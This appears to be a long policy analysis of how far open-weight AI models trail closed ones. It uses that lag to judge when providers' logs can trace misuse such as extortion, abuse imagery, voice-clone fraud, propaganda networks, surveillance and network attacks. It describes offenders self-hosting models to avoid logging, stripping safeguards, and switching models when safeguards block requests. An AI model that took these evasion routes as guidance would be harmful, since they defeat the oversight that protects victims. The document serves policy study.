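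Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI compared it with specific closed models but did not state a lag in months, so the table below bases GLM-5.2's lag on those models' release dates.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another scale that covers many tests. He measured each open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

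Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a person. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called Mozilla's report partly advocacy. Mozilla's estimate is still close to Epoch AI's.

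Another comparison, from 2026, covered 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, with questions that are not public. It measured the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open-weight model doing so, and repeated this at scores usually 5 percentage points apart. This produced about 110 measurements of the lag.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model and past leaders, on the ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
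| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Chinese and American models, on CAISI's own runs | 8 months, against about 2 on the developer's figures |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Chinese and American models, on CAISI's own runs | Level with GPT-5.2 overall (6 months) and with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber (just over 4) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | First closed and first open-weight model to pass each score | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
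| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

### Public tests and private ones

Questions from a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also train on problems that closely resemble the test, or keep adjusting a model until its benchmark scores go up. In either case the score rises by more than the model's ability on new work. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

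DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both fit this pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, the software-rewriting test that CAISI built and keeps private, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 74% and 79%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

But contamination can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro did just as badly on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which are public, scoring an estimated 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5. Both the puzzles and PortBench require a model to work through many steps with software tools. Open-weight models may be weaker at that kind of work, and developers may prefer to report the tests on which their models do well. Either would produce a large gap between CAISI's results and the developer's, even if no questions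 had leaked.

The private tests also have problems. Some are only partly private, and OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the best known. This could make closed models look better than they are. People who test open-weight models on secret questions also tend to use outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions, and these companies sometimes run the models slightly badly. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

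An older example shows that two tests can give very different lags for the same model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, neither DeepSeek-R1 nor any other open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on these tasks. By Raschka's measure, R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, which is the time since o1-preview's release. The WeirdML analysis calls its conclusions tentative because it had very little data, but a standard index can evidently miss a gap that matters on unfamiliar work.

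An AI agent breaking into an unfamiliar network has to handle many steps that no benchmark covers, so the general lag for that kind of use is probably longer than four months. Direct tests of hacking ability are better evidence where they exist. AISI's tests showed a lag of four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

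### When the clock starts and stops

Raschka gives two lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days and 93 days, both based on the same score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026, and another 29 days had passed by the time Raschka wrote on 3 December. The 64-day figure measures how quickly Moonshot caught up with Fable 5.1. The 93-day figure is more useful to an investigator looking at an attack from the week Raschka wrote, because it measures how old the best freely available capability was by then.

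Another choice is whether to look forwards from a closed model or backwards from an open-weight one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, shows how much this can matter. TIME reported that it was the first open model to match the original GPT-4, after about 16 months. Raschka put Llama 71 days behind at release. On the ECI, Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so by that measure it had no lag.

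The 16-month figure is the time from GPT-4's release until an open-weight model matched it. GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead at release and led the ECI for about a year. The other two figures are measured backwards, from Llama to the closed models it could match. Closed models had not moved very far past GPT-4 by then, so when Llama caught up with GPT-4 it was also close to the newest models.

The argument about tracing depends on how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models, which nobody can measure until one has caught up. Every current estimate is based on past gaps, and applying it to a model released this month assumes that developers will close the new gap about as fast as they closed the old ones.

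### Countries in place of licences

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones. People often read its results as a comparison of closed and open-weight models, which is mostly accurate because the best American models are closed and the best Chinese ones are usually open-weight.

Some Chinese models are closed. For about a week in spring 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, until Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.1, which scored slightly higher. American companies also publish weights. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

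Whether people can download a model matters more for tracing than which country it comes from, so the relevant lag is that of the best open-weight model from any country.

### Models without a score

An index can include only models that enough people have tested. A missing open-weight model makes the lag look too long only if it would have taken the lead among open-weight models. Epoch AI's May data had no ECI score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a month old, but this probably made little difference, because CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6 already scored higher than GPT-5. In October 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had no score yet, and Epoch AI thought it would likely beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 once it did, but in the 2026 data it is slightly behind.

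Missing closed models have the opposite effect. Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that the leading companies may have stronger models than they have released, in which case the true frontier is further ahead than any public index shows. This omission is serious when measuring who leads in AI research, but it matters much less for tracing misuse by outsiders, who can't send requests to an unreleased model.

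## From a lag in months to a set of uses

To determine whether the man who extorted the freight company could have done it with a downloaded model, an investigator has to know how capable a model the extortion required and compare that with the best open-weight model available on the day. Knowing only that open-weight models lag by four months is not enough.

Write C for the capability of the best hosted model on a given date, O for that of the best open-weight model, and T for the capability threshold of some use. The use is hosted-only on that date if

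O < T ≤ C

If T is above C, no model that outsiders can access is good enough for the job. If T is at or below O, a downloaded model is good enough.

A use enters the hosted-only set when a closed model reaches T and leaves when someone publishes weights that reach T. The time in between is the lag at that level of capability. As long as open-weight models keep improving, every use eventually leaves, but new ones keep entering, so the set moves up the scale and doesn't necessarily shrink. Its size depends on the gap between O and C and on how many uses have thresholds in that gap.

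### Five invented uses

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score on its index, the ECI, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This example assumes that the top hosted and open-weight scores both rise smoothly at that pace and stay 8 points apart, the average gap in the first five months of 2026. On 1 January the best hosted model scores 160 and the best open-weight model 152. By the end of the year the top scores are 174 and 166. The uses and thresholds in this table are made up, and the last column shows the results for a 4-point gap.

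| Use | Threshold | Hosted model reaches it | Open-weight model reaches it (8 points behind) | Open-weight model reaches it (4 points behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging invoices that fool an auditor | 154 | 28 July, year before | 22 February | 9 November, year before |
| Extorting a freight company | 158 | 9 November, year before | 6 June | 22 February |
| Running 1,000 fake job interviews at once | 163 | 20 March | 14 October | 2 July |
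| Breaking into a regional bank | 167 | 2 July | 27 January, year after | 14 October |
| Taking over a mobile phone network | 172 | 9 November | 6 June, year after | 22 February, year after |

With the 8-point gap, forging invoices and extorting the freight company are hosted-only on 1 January. By 31 December both have left the hosted-only set, the fake interviews have entered and left it, and the uses involving the bank and the phone network are the only two in it. During the year, the set sometimes drops to one use for a few weeks. Each use stays in the set for 8/14 of a year, or just under seven months.

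If the lag is halved and the pace stays the same, the gap also halves, to 4 points. There is then at most one hosted-only use at any time, and for two periods of about four weeks there are none. Someone who extorted a freight company on 1 April would have used a hosted model under the original lag, but could have used a downloaded one under the halved lag.

A shorter lag means each use stays hosted-only for less time, but it doesn't always mean there are fewer such uses. If open-weight and hosted models both improved twice as fast and stayed 8 points apart, each use would be hosted-only for half as long, but new ones would appear twice as often, so the number on a typical day would be about the same. The gap in points is therefore a better guide to the number of hosted-only uses than the lag in months.

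*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), reports both the lag and the scores for real models. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Any uses that required a score between 52 and 60 still needed a hosted model, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how many such uses there were.

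Nobody knows how real thresholds are spaced. If five uses all had a threshold of 170, the set would gain all five in one day and lose them seven months later. If no prohibited use needed a model better than 172, the set would be empty once open-weight models reached 172, however far ahead closed models were by then. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the term "performance ceiling" for the point where a better model stops being more useful for a task. For example, software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and later improvements have made little practical difference.

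### Seven months or four

In the example, each use stays in the set for seven months, but Epoch AI's headline lag is four months. At 14 points a year, four months accounts for only 4.7 of the 8 points, which leaves more than three unexplained.

Most of them disappear because of the 5% rule, which shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points. Under the stricter rule, the lag is six months, or 7 points at this pace.

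The remaining month may come from the date from which Epoch AI counts the lag, and from changes to the index between May and September. Epoch AI estimated the 8 points in May and the 14 points a year in September. GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by just under 8 points in the May data and by almost 11 in the September data.

The choice matters in the freight company example. A hosted model first became good enough to extort the company on 9 November. With a four-month lag, a downloaded model is good enough from about 9 March, the day the attacker's agent copied the staff database. With a seven-month lag, the attacker would have needed a hosted model until June.

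Real models don't improve smoothly either. In Epoch AI's September data, the best open-weight model in early July was GLM-5.2, which scored 152.0. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Every use with a threshold between those scores was therefore due to leave the set on the same day, though some had been in it much longer than others. A use with a threshold of 153 had been hosted-only for more than eight months, since Google released Gemini 3 Pro the previous November. A use with a threshold of 157 had been hosted-only for less than five months, since the release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March.

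Kimi K3 also cut the gap to the leading closed model from more than 10 points to about 5. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. Break-ins that Kimi K3's ECI score suggests it could carry out may therefore still require a hosted model.

### When is a model good enough?

The table gives each use one exact threshold, but no real use has one. Pilz and colleagues point out that most thresholds are gradual. Language models, for example, improved rapidly but continuously from incoherent sentences to usable text.

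A model that succeeds at a job 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, and a 90% chance in 22. Repeated tries can also be cheap. At the prices AISI lists, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro through a long simulated attack 71 times for the cost of one run with Claude Opus.

CAISI's scores imply that if GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time. With 34 independent tries, DeepSeek would have a 90% chance of solving the task at least once. If each try cost as much as one of AISI's simulated attacks, closing the gap between the two models this way would cost about $40.

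But attempts are often not independent. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps, and on average GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack a hacking skill or because they lose track of a long task. If a model lacks the skill for the next step, it will probably fail every time. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice an early attempt and block later ones. Repetition helps most when the attacker can practise in private, for example by looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on his own computer.

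The threshold also depends on the user's skill. AISI sorts its shorter hacking tasks by the human experience they normally require, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to ten or more years in the field. A beginner needs a model that can do the whole job, while an expert can do the hard parts herself and leave the tedious ones to a weaker model. Extorting the freight company might require a model at 158 for the beginner and 145 for the expert, who could then have used a downloaded model all along. If so, provider records will be most reliable for catching the least skilled operators.

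Hardware has a similar effect. According to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, the best that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points behind. If thresholds were evenly spread along the index, someone with one graphics processor would have more than seven times as many uses out of reach on their own hardware as someone with a data centre.

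The software around a model, such as the program that lets it use tools and keep notes, also affects what it can do. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Suppose someone writes agent software that makes a model perform as if it scored 3 points higher. On 1 January in the example, the best open-weight model would perform like one that scored 155, and forging invoices would leave the set without anyone releasing a new model. The same software might also work with closed models, in which case new uses would enter the set at the top.

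All this makes thresholds hard to measure precisely, and the uncertainty is large compared with the gap between hosted and open-weight models. Suppose testers can establish only that extorting the freight company needs a model scoring between 155 and 161. An investigator can be sure that the job requires a hosted model only on dates when the best hosted model scores at least 161 and the best open-weight model still scores below 155. Both conditions hold for less than two months if the gap is 8 points, and never if it is 4.

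### Needing a model and being helped by one

An experienced crew can extort companies without a language model, as people did long before these models existed. A hosted model might save the crew a few weeks of work, but if the provider banned them, they would carry on by hand.

Whether a use requires a hosted model depends on what the particular operator would do without one. A beginner might give up, the crew would work more slowly, and someone else might switch to a downloaded model and accept a few more mistakes. Only the beginner has to leave records with a provider. Premise 3, that some prohibited uses need more capability than open-weight models have, is strictly true only of people like him.

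RedMonk, a technology analyst firm, uses a looser standard. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, it argues that whether a model is good enough for practical work matters more than its raw capability. It cites the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a sign that closed models had become good enough. Open-weight models seem to have reached that level between April and July 2026, depending on the definition. That is a delay of five to eight months before ordinary users could switch without much loss, though some could have managed with a worse model earlier.

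Help from a hosted model still matters for tracing. If the model lets one person do in a week what used to take five people a month, many more people may try, and those who use it will leave records. But a careful operator can decide that the time saved isn't worth leaving a record with the provider, and do the work without the hosted model.

Evidence from a real operation rarely settles which kind of case it is. A provider's logs record what the model did, but not whether the operator would have managed without it. Testers could get closer to an answer by giving the same job to three similar groups of people, one with a hosted model, one with an open-weight model and one with no model. If only the group with the hosted model succeeded, the job would be hosted-only for people like them.

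### Diffusion, buffers and preparation time

The idea of a period in which only a few companies have a capability is older than the argument about tracing. Pilz and colleagues developed it to work out who could train a model with a dangerous capability, and when. In their model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on computing power for training. Chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, so the same money buys more each year. This has two effects:

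- **The access effect:** a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance. The biggest spenders benefit as well, so they keep reaching new capabilities first.

They follow an imaginary "Capability X" through three kinds of developer. A large company first trains a model that has it, later a company with a moderate budget can, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company has developed better capabilities, just as closed models in the five-use example keep adding new uses at the frontier.

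In the basic model, the individual has to wait until training is affordable. Pilz and colleagues add that publishing weights removes the wait, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a model that someone else paid to train. They call the time before a dangerous capability spreads a "critical period" and say governments should use it to prepare. They also suggest that cloud companies could watch for suspicious activity on their machines, which could help attribute harm and hold people liable.

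In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the same period an adaptation buffer. She argues against trying to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely, and bases her argument on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time, and a government can keep monitoring it because only a few companies build those models. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. That ability costs less to develop every year, until controlling it would require monitoring everybody.

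Each use in the hosted-only set requires a fixed level of capability. Toner argues that trying to keep a use in that set forever would be ineffective and highly invasive. She would use the lag to improve security at power companies, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society should adapt to new capabilities as well as restrict them.

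AISI's "preparation time" is narrower, because it concerns only people who defend computer networks and can use the best closed models in the meantime. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, before it shrank to 4 to 7 months.

### Time to defend and time to trace

The time left for both defence and tracing shrinks as open-weight models catch up, but a defence can keep working after the weights are public. If the freight company fixes a flaw in January, the flaw is still fixed in August. A provider's records from January help trace only what people did on its service in January or before.

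Defenders can also start earlier, because a developer can give them a new model before releasing it to everyone else. Until that release, outsiders can't use the model, so they leave no records of misuse. Toner points out that better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, because defenders can start work once they know a capability is coming. Forecasts don't help an investigator, who needs an account that somebody has already used.

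Defenders don't always benefit from their head start. @IT reports that when attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, the company asked closed frontier models for help. The models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight GLM model instead.

Successful defence can lengthen the time for tracing. Pilz and colleagues note that success in some contests depends on being better than the opponent, and a break-in is such a contest. Suppose freight companies improve their security on 1 April and raise the threshold for extorting them from 158 to 165. In the example with the 8-point gap, no model is then good enough until the best hosted model reaches 165 on 11 May. Open-weight models reach it on 5 December. Without the improvements, extortion would have left the hosted-only set on 6 June, so investigators gain about six months in which an attacker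 who needs AI has to go through a provider.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* is much more pessimistic about tracing. It argues that because high-performance models can run on local hardware, it is no longer possible to detect their misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to verify what people use them for. This is largely right about what providers can see when open-weight models are already capable enough for a use. If a weapons-related use requires a more capable model, a provider could still see the requests.

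Even then, an operator can wait for open-weight models to catch up. In the example, only a hosted model is good enough to rob the bank in July, but a thief could use downloaded weights seven months later. If the bank is still as worth robbing in late January and hasn't improved its security, investigators will have no provider records to trace. Waiting is harder for someone who wants to disrupt an election in November or steal the plans for next week's attack. The hosted-only set is therefore most useful for tracing people who need a new capability soon.

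## Uses that no longer need a frontier model

Some prohibited uses no longer require a hosted model, including making sexual abuse images, cloning voices for fraud, running fake news sites, and sorting people's messages or faces. The evidence that offenders use open-weight models is strong for abuse images and for at least one propaganda network, but much weaker for fraud and surveillance.

### Sexual images

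The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that such images are illegal in Britain no matter how they were made. In the United States, prosecutors can charge people who use AI to make them under child abuse laws if the image shows a real child, and under obscenity laws if it doesn't. But a district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession. South Korea made it a crime even to view sexually explicit deepfakes after thousands of them circulated in 2024, targeting more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military.

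Making AI-generated abuse images requires a model that can produce realistic pictures of people and has no working safeguards. It doesn't require reasoning or the ability to carry out long tasks, so open-weight models were good enough early on. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) was already documenting such images in 2023. A 2026 paper from the Council of the EU reports that many dark-web users still use an open-weight image model from 2022, although newer ones are available.

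Realistic video took longer. IWF recorded 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that many more open-weight video models became available in 2025, but that the count also depends on where analysts search and what the public reports. The number of still images is rising too. IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

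IWF calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 models that people had adapted for this purpose, some of them using images of known victims. Offenders on some forums warn each other against cloud services because of surveillance, data retention and traceability, and some forums ban members who try to use them. This is unusually direct evidence for the argument about tracing, because these offenders avoid hosted models precisely because they know providers keep records.

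The IWF estimates that open-weight models are several months behind commercial ones in sophistication. That lag affects how realistic the newest images look, but less realistic images can still be illegal.

### Voices and faces in fraud

Fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, and some rules also address AI specifically. In February 2024, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's prior consent.

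To impersonate someone's daughter on the phone, a fraudster needs a model that can copy her voice from a short recording. By early 2024, several developers had published weights for models that could do this from a few seconds of speech. The copy doesn't have to be perfect, since a phone line hides some flaws and a frightened parent may not notice the rest. Free software for swapping faces in live video has existed since 2021.

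In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. In *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the director of Europol, the European police agency, writes of an "online fraud epidemic". Neither the Arup case nor the director's statement is evidence that fraudsters use open-weight models. If nobody recorded the call, the victim may have only a phone number and bank transfer details, so investigators often have no audio or video to analyse. Open-weight models are clearly good enough for many of these frauds, but nobody knows how often fraudsters choose them.

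### A propaganda network with its own server

Few laws ban propaganda as such. Social media companies forbid fake accounts, AI providers forbid covert influence operations, and governments sometimes impose sanctions on the people who run such operations. At the end of 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that used AI to produce disinformation with money from Russian military intelligence. The Treasury found that the organisation had built its own server for its AI tools to avoid foreign hosting services that would block it.

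The Center supports CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 sites that the network set up between January and September 2025. Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them. It also thinks the network very likely uses self-hosted models, based on several pieces of evidence:

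- A server linked to Dougan had a login page for software that people use to chat with self-hosted models.
- In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that called a program for running models locally.
- At a meeting in Moscow, he complained that Western models were biased and described retraining an "uncensored" version of Meta's open-weight Llama on Russian state media.
- One article contained a leftover message in which the model gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge.

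Insikt Group is less sure which model it was. Its best guess is a modified Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. That model's knowledge cutoff is March 2023, two months later than the date in the leftover message, but the cutoff dates that models give are often wrong. A model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one gaming graphics card.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. It found text on 50 of the sites that was evidently not meant for readers, such as the model's comments on its own instructions. One article included a ten-point checklist with instructions for the model to condemn President Macron, praise Putin and avoid mentioning other media.

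To find out which models the network used, they had seven models rewrite the articles. A language model tends to change AI-written text less than human-written text, because AI-written text already follows similar patterns. The results supported Insikt Group's view that the network used Llama 3, and suggested that it also used models from the French company Mistral.

The articles don't identify the operator, but investigators linked the network to Dougan through web hosting, site registrations and his public statements. His case shows that investigators can still identify an operator without a provider's records, especially if the operator speaks publicly.

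Self-hosting seems to have somewhat lowered the quality of the network's output. Insikt Group notes that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, which may explain some of the mistakes. But most of the AI-written articles only had to make the sites look like working news outlets. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted a mention on social media. The rest published rewritten news, and a small model can rewrite news well enough.

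*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small open-weight models suit covert operators who care more about deniability than quality. In its experiments, AI personas wrote very consistently, which could help investigators link accounts run by the same operator.

### Can a small model change people's minds?

Fake accounts that argue with people one by one need a model that can persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with political statements before and after discussing one of 707 issues with a model. Most models had instructions to argue for a particular position. The study measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, in points on a 100-point scale, between people who had a persuasive conversation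 and people who did not.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training computing power associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Training after the main run made a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size, moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points.

The researchers then tried to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly above the older GPT-4o.

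However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service. An operator who copied this setup exactly would send every conversation to OpenAI for scoring. Open-weight models have since overtaken GPT-4o on general benchmarks, so one of them could probably do the scoring instead, though the study didn't test this. The operator would also need thousands of conversations, with measurements of each person's opinions before and after, and this data may be harder to get than a good model.

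### What frontier models still add

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. In the first three, the human persuaders and the models argued for the same British policies:

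| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament, about 3 hours of conversation | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

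In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

The models' advantage came mostly from how much they wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a weaker model that gets more facts wrong may be nearly as persuasive. Open-weight models can also write long replies quickly, although the study tested only closed models.

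*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also tested only closed models, in two experiments with 19,145 people. On immigration, conversations with AI increased support for a policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video ad. An earlier study had found no clear difference between AI and such ads, and Chen and colleagues think general progress in AI explains the improvement. But the prompt also mattered a lot, since telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its effect by 4.4 points, more than the 3.6-point gap between the most and least persuasive models on immigration.

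So frontier models probably still add persuasive power, though neither study measured how much they add over the best open-weight models of 2026. In the 2025 study, the newer GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with about 9 for the improved Llama. At those rates, about 1,300 conversations with Llama would shift opinion as much as 1,000 with GPT-4o. The extra 300 conversations would cost little to run, but it would be harder to find 300 more people willing to discuss politics with a stranger for nine minutes. Someone using GPT-4o would also be limited by the difficulty of finding participants.

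The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero, which left the AI only 1.5 points ahead. For an operator who wants to change opinions lastingly, reaching people repeatedly may matter more than having the best model.

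### Sorting messages and faces

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. But it doesn't cover systems used only for national security, which leaves out many of the agencies most likely to run mass surveillance.

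Face recognition doesn't need a language model. Free software was already more than 99% accurate on a standard set of photographs by 2017, though poor camera footage is much harder. In their study of CopyCop, Icard and colleagues used open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters to extract details from thousands of articles, label their topics, rate how negative they were and flag leaked instructions. An intelligence service could sort private messages in much the same way. The clearest known case of a state doing something similar is the surveillance system in Mali, which uses locally run models to write reports on people.

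Better models still help, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms when there are many messages. Suppose an agency collects 10 million messages a day and wants to find 100 of them. If its model wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff have about 100,000 irrelevant messages to read, compared with about 10,000 if it wrongly flags 0.1%. But the agency can reduce that number without a hosted model by running a small model on every message and a larger open-weight one on those the small model flags.

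### Volume, difficulty and permanence

These uses all need many fairly easy pieces of work. If one fake article is bad, the network can publish another, and a fraudster whose voice clone fails on one parent can call the next. In a long break-in, by contrast, a model that can't get past step 11 never reaches step 12, even if it could do all the other steps. Uses that need volume therefore tend to leave the hosted-only set earlier than uses that need one difficult thing to go right.

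A change in the lag can't make these uses require a frontier model again. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, in three years the lag would be more than three years, and many new uses might require a hosted model. But CopyCop could keep using Llama 3, and offenders could keep using the image model from 2022, because the copies they have will work as well as they do now.

A use that no longer needs a frontier model will need one again only if it becomes harder to carry out. Banks could require a second check before a large transfer, so that a cloned voice isn't enough. Social media companies could get better at spotting fake accounts. Some frauds and influence operations might then need a better model than anyone can download, at least for a while. An offender making abuse images doesn't have to get past a bank or fool a stranger, so in practice that use will never need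 a frontier model again.

### People who still use hosted services

Many offenders still use hosted services. In January 2026, X restricted its AI model Grok after users had it sexualise pictures of women and children, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). Those users sent their requests to a company that could log them, even though they could have downloaded an image model.

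In a similar case involving impersonation, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The audio came from the hosted service ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

Providers' records remain useful against people who act on impulse, don't know how to run a model or don't expect anyone to investigate. In the South Korean cases, more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. Even on the dark web, some people presumably use cloud services, since some forums ban members for it. No one knows how many offenders are this careless.

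## Cyber operations: which still need a hosted model

Hacking is the best-measured prohibited use of AI. Testers can build a simulated network or install a copy of a browser, let a model attack it, and count how often the attacks succeed, without harming anyone. In 2026, government institutes in Britain and the United States, AI developers, Epoch AI and the security company Irregular repeatedly ran such tests.

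On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected defenders. At the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can do some of the same hacking tasks.

The table lists five kinds of operation, roughly from easiest to hardest. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to gain access or control that the program should prevent.

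| Operation | First closed model | First open-weight model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws in software | No clear first | No clear first | None by August 2026 |
| Narrow hacking tasks, at the frontier level of February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Building exploits from published fixes | Mythos Preview, April 2026 or earlier | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Almost 5 months |
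| Full exploits of a hardened browser engine | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Almost 5 months |
| A complete 32-step attack on a simulated network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Under 4 months |

These are the release dates of models that later passed a published test, so an earlier, untested model may also have been good enough.

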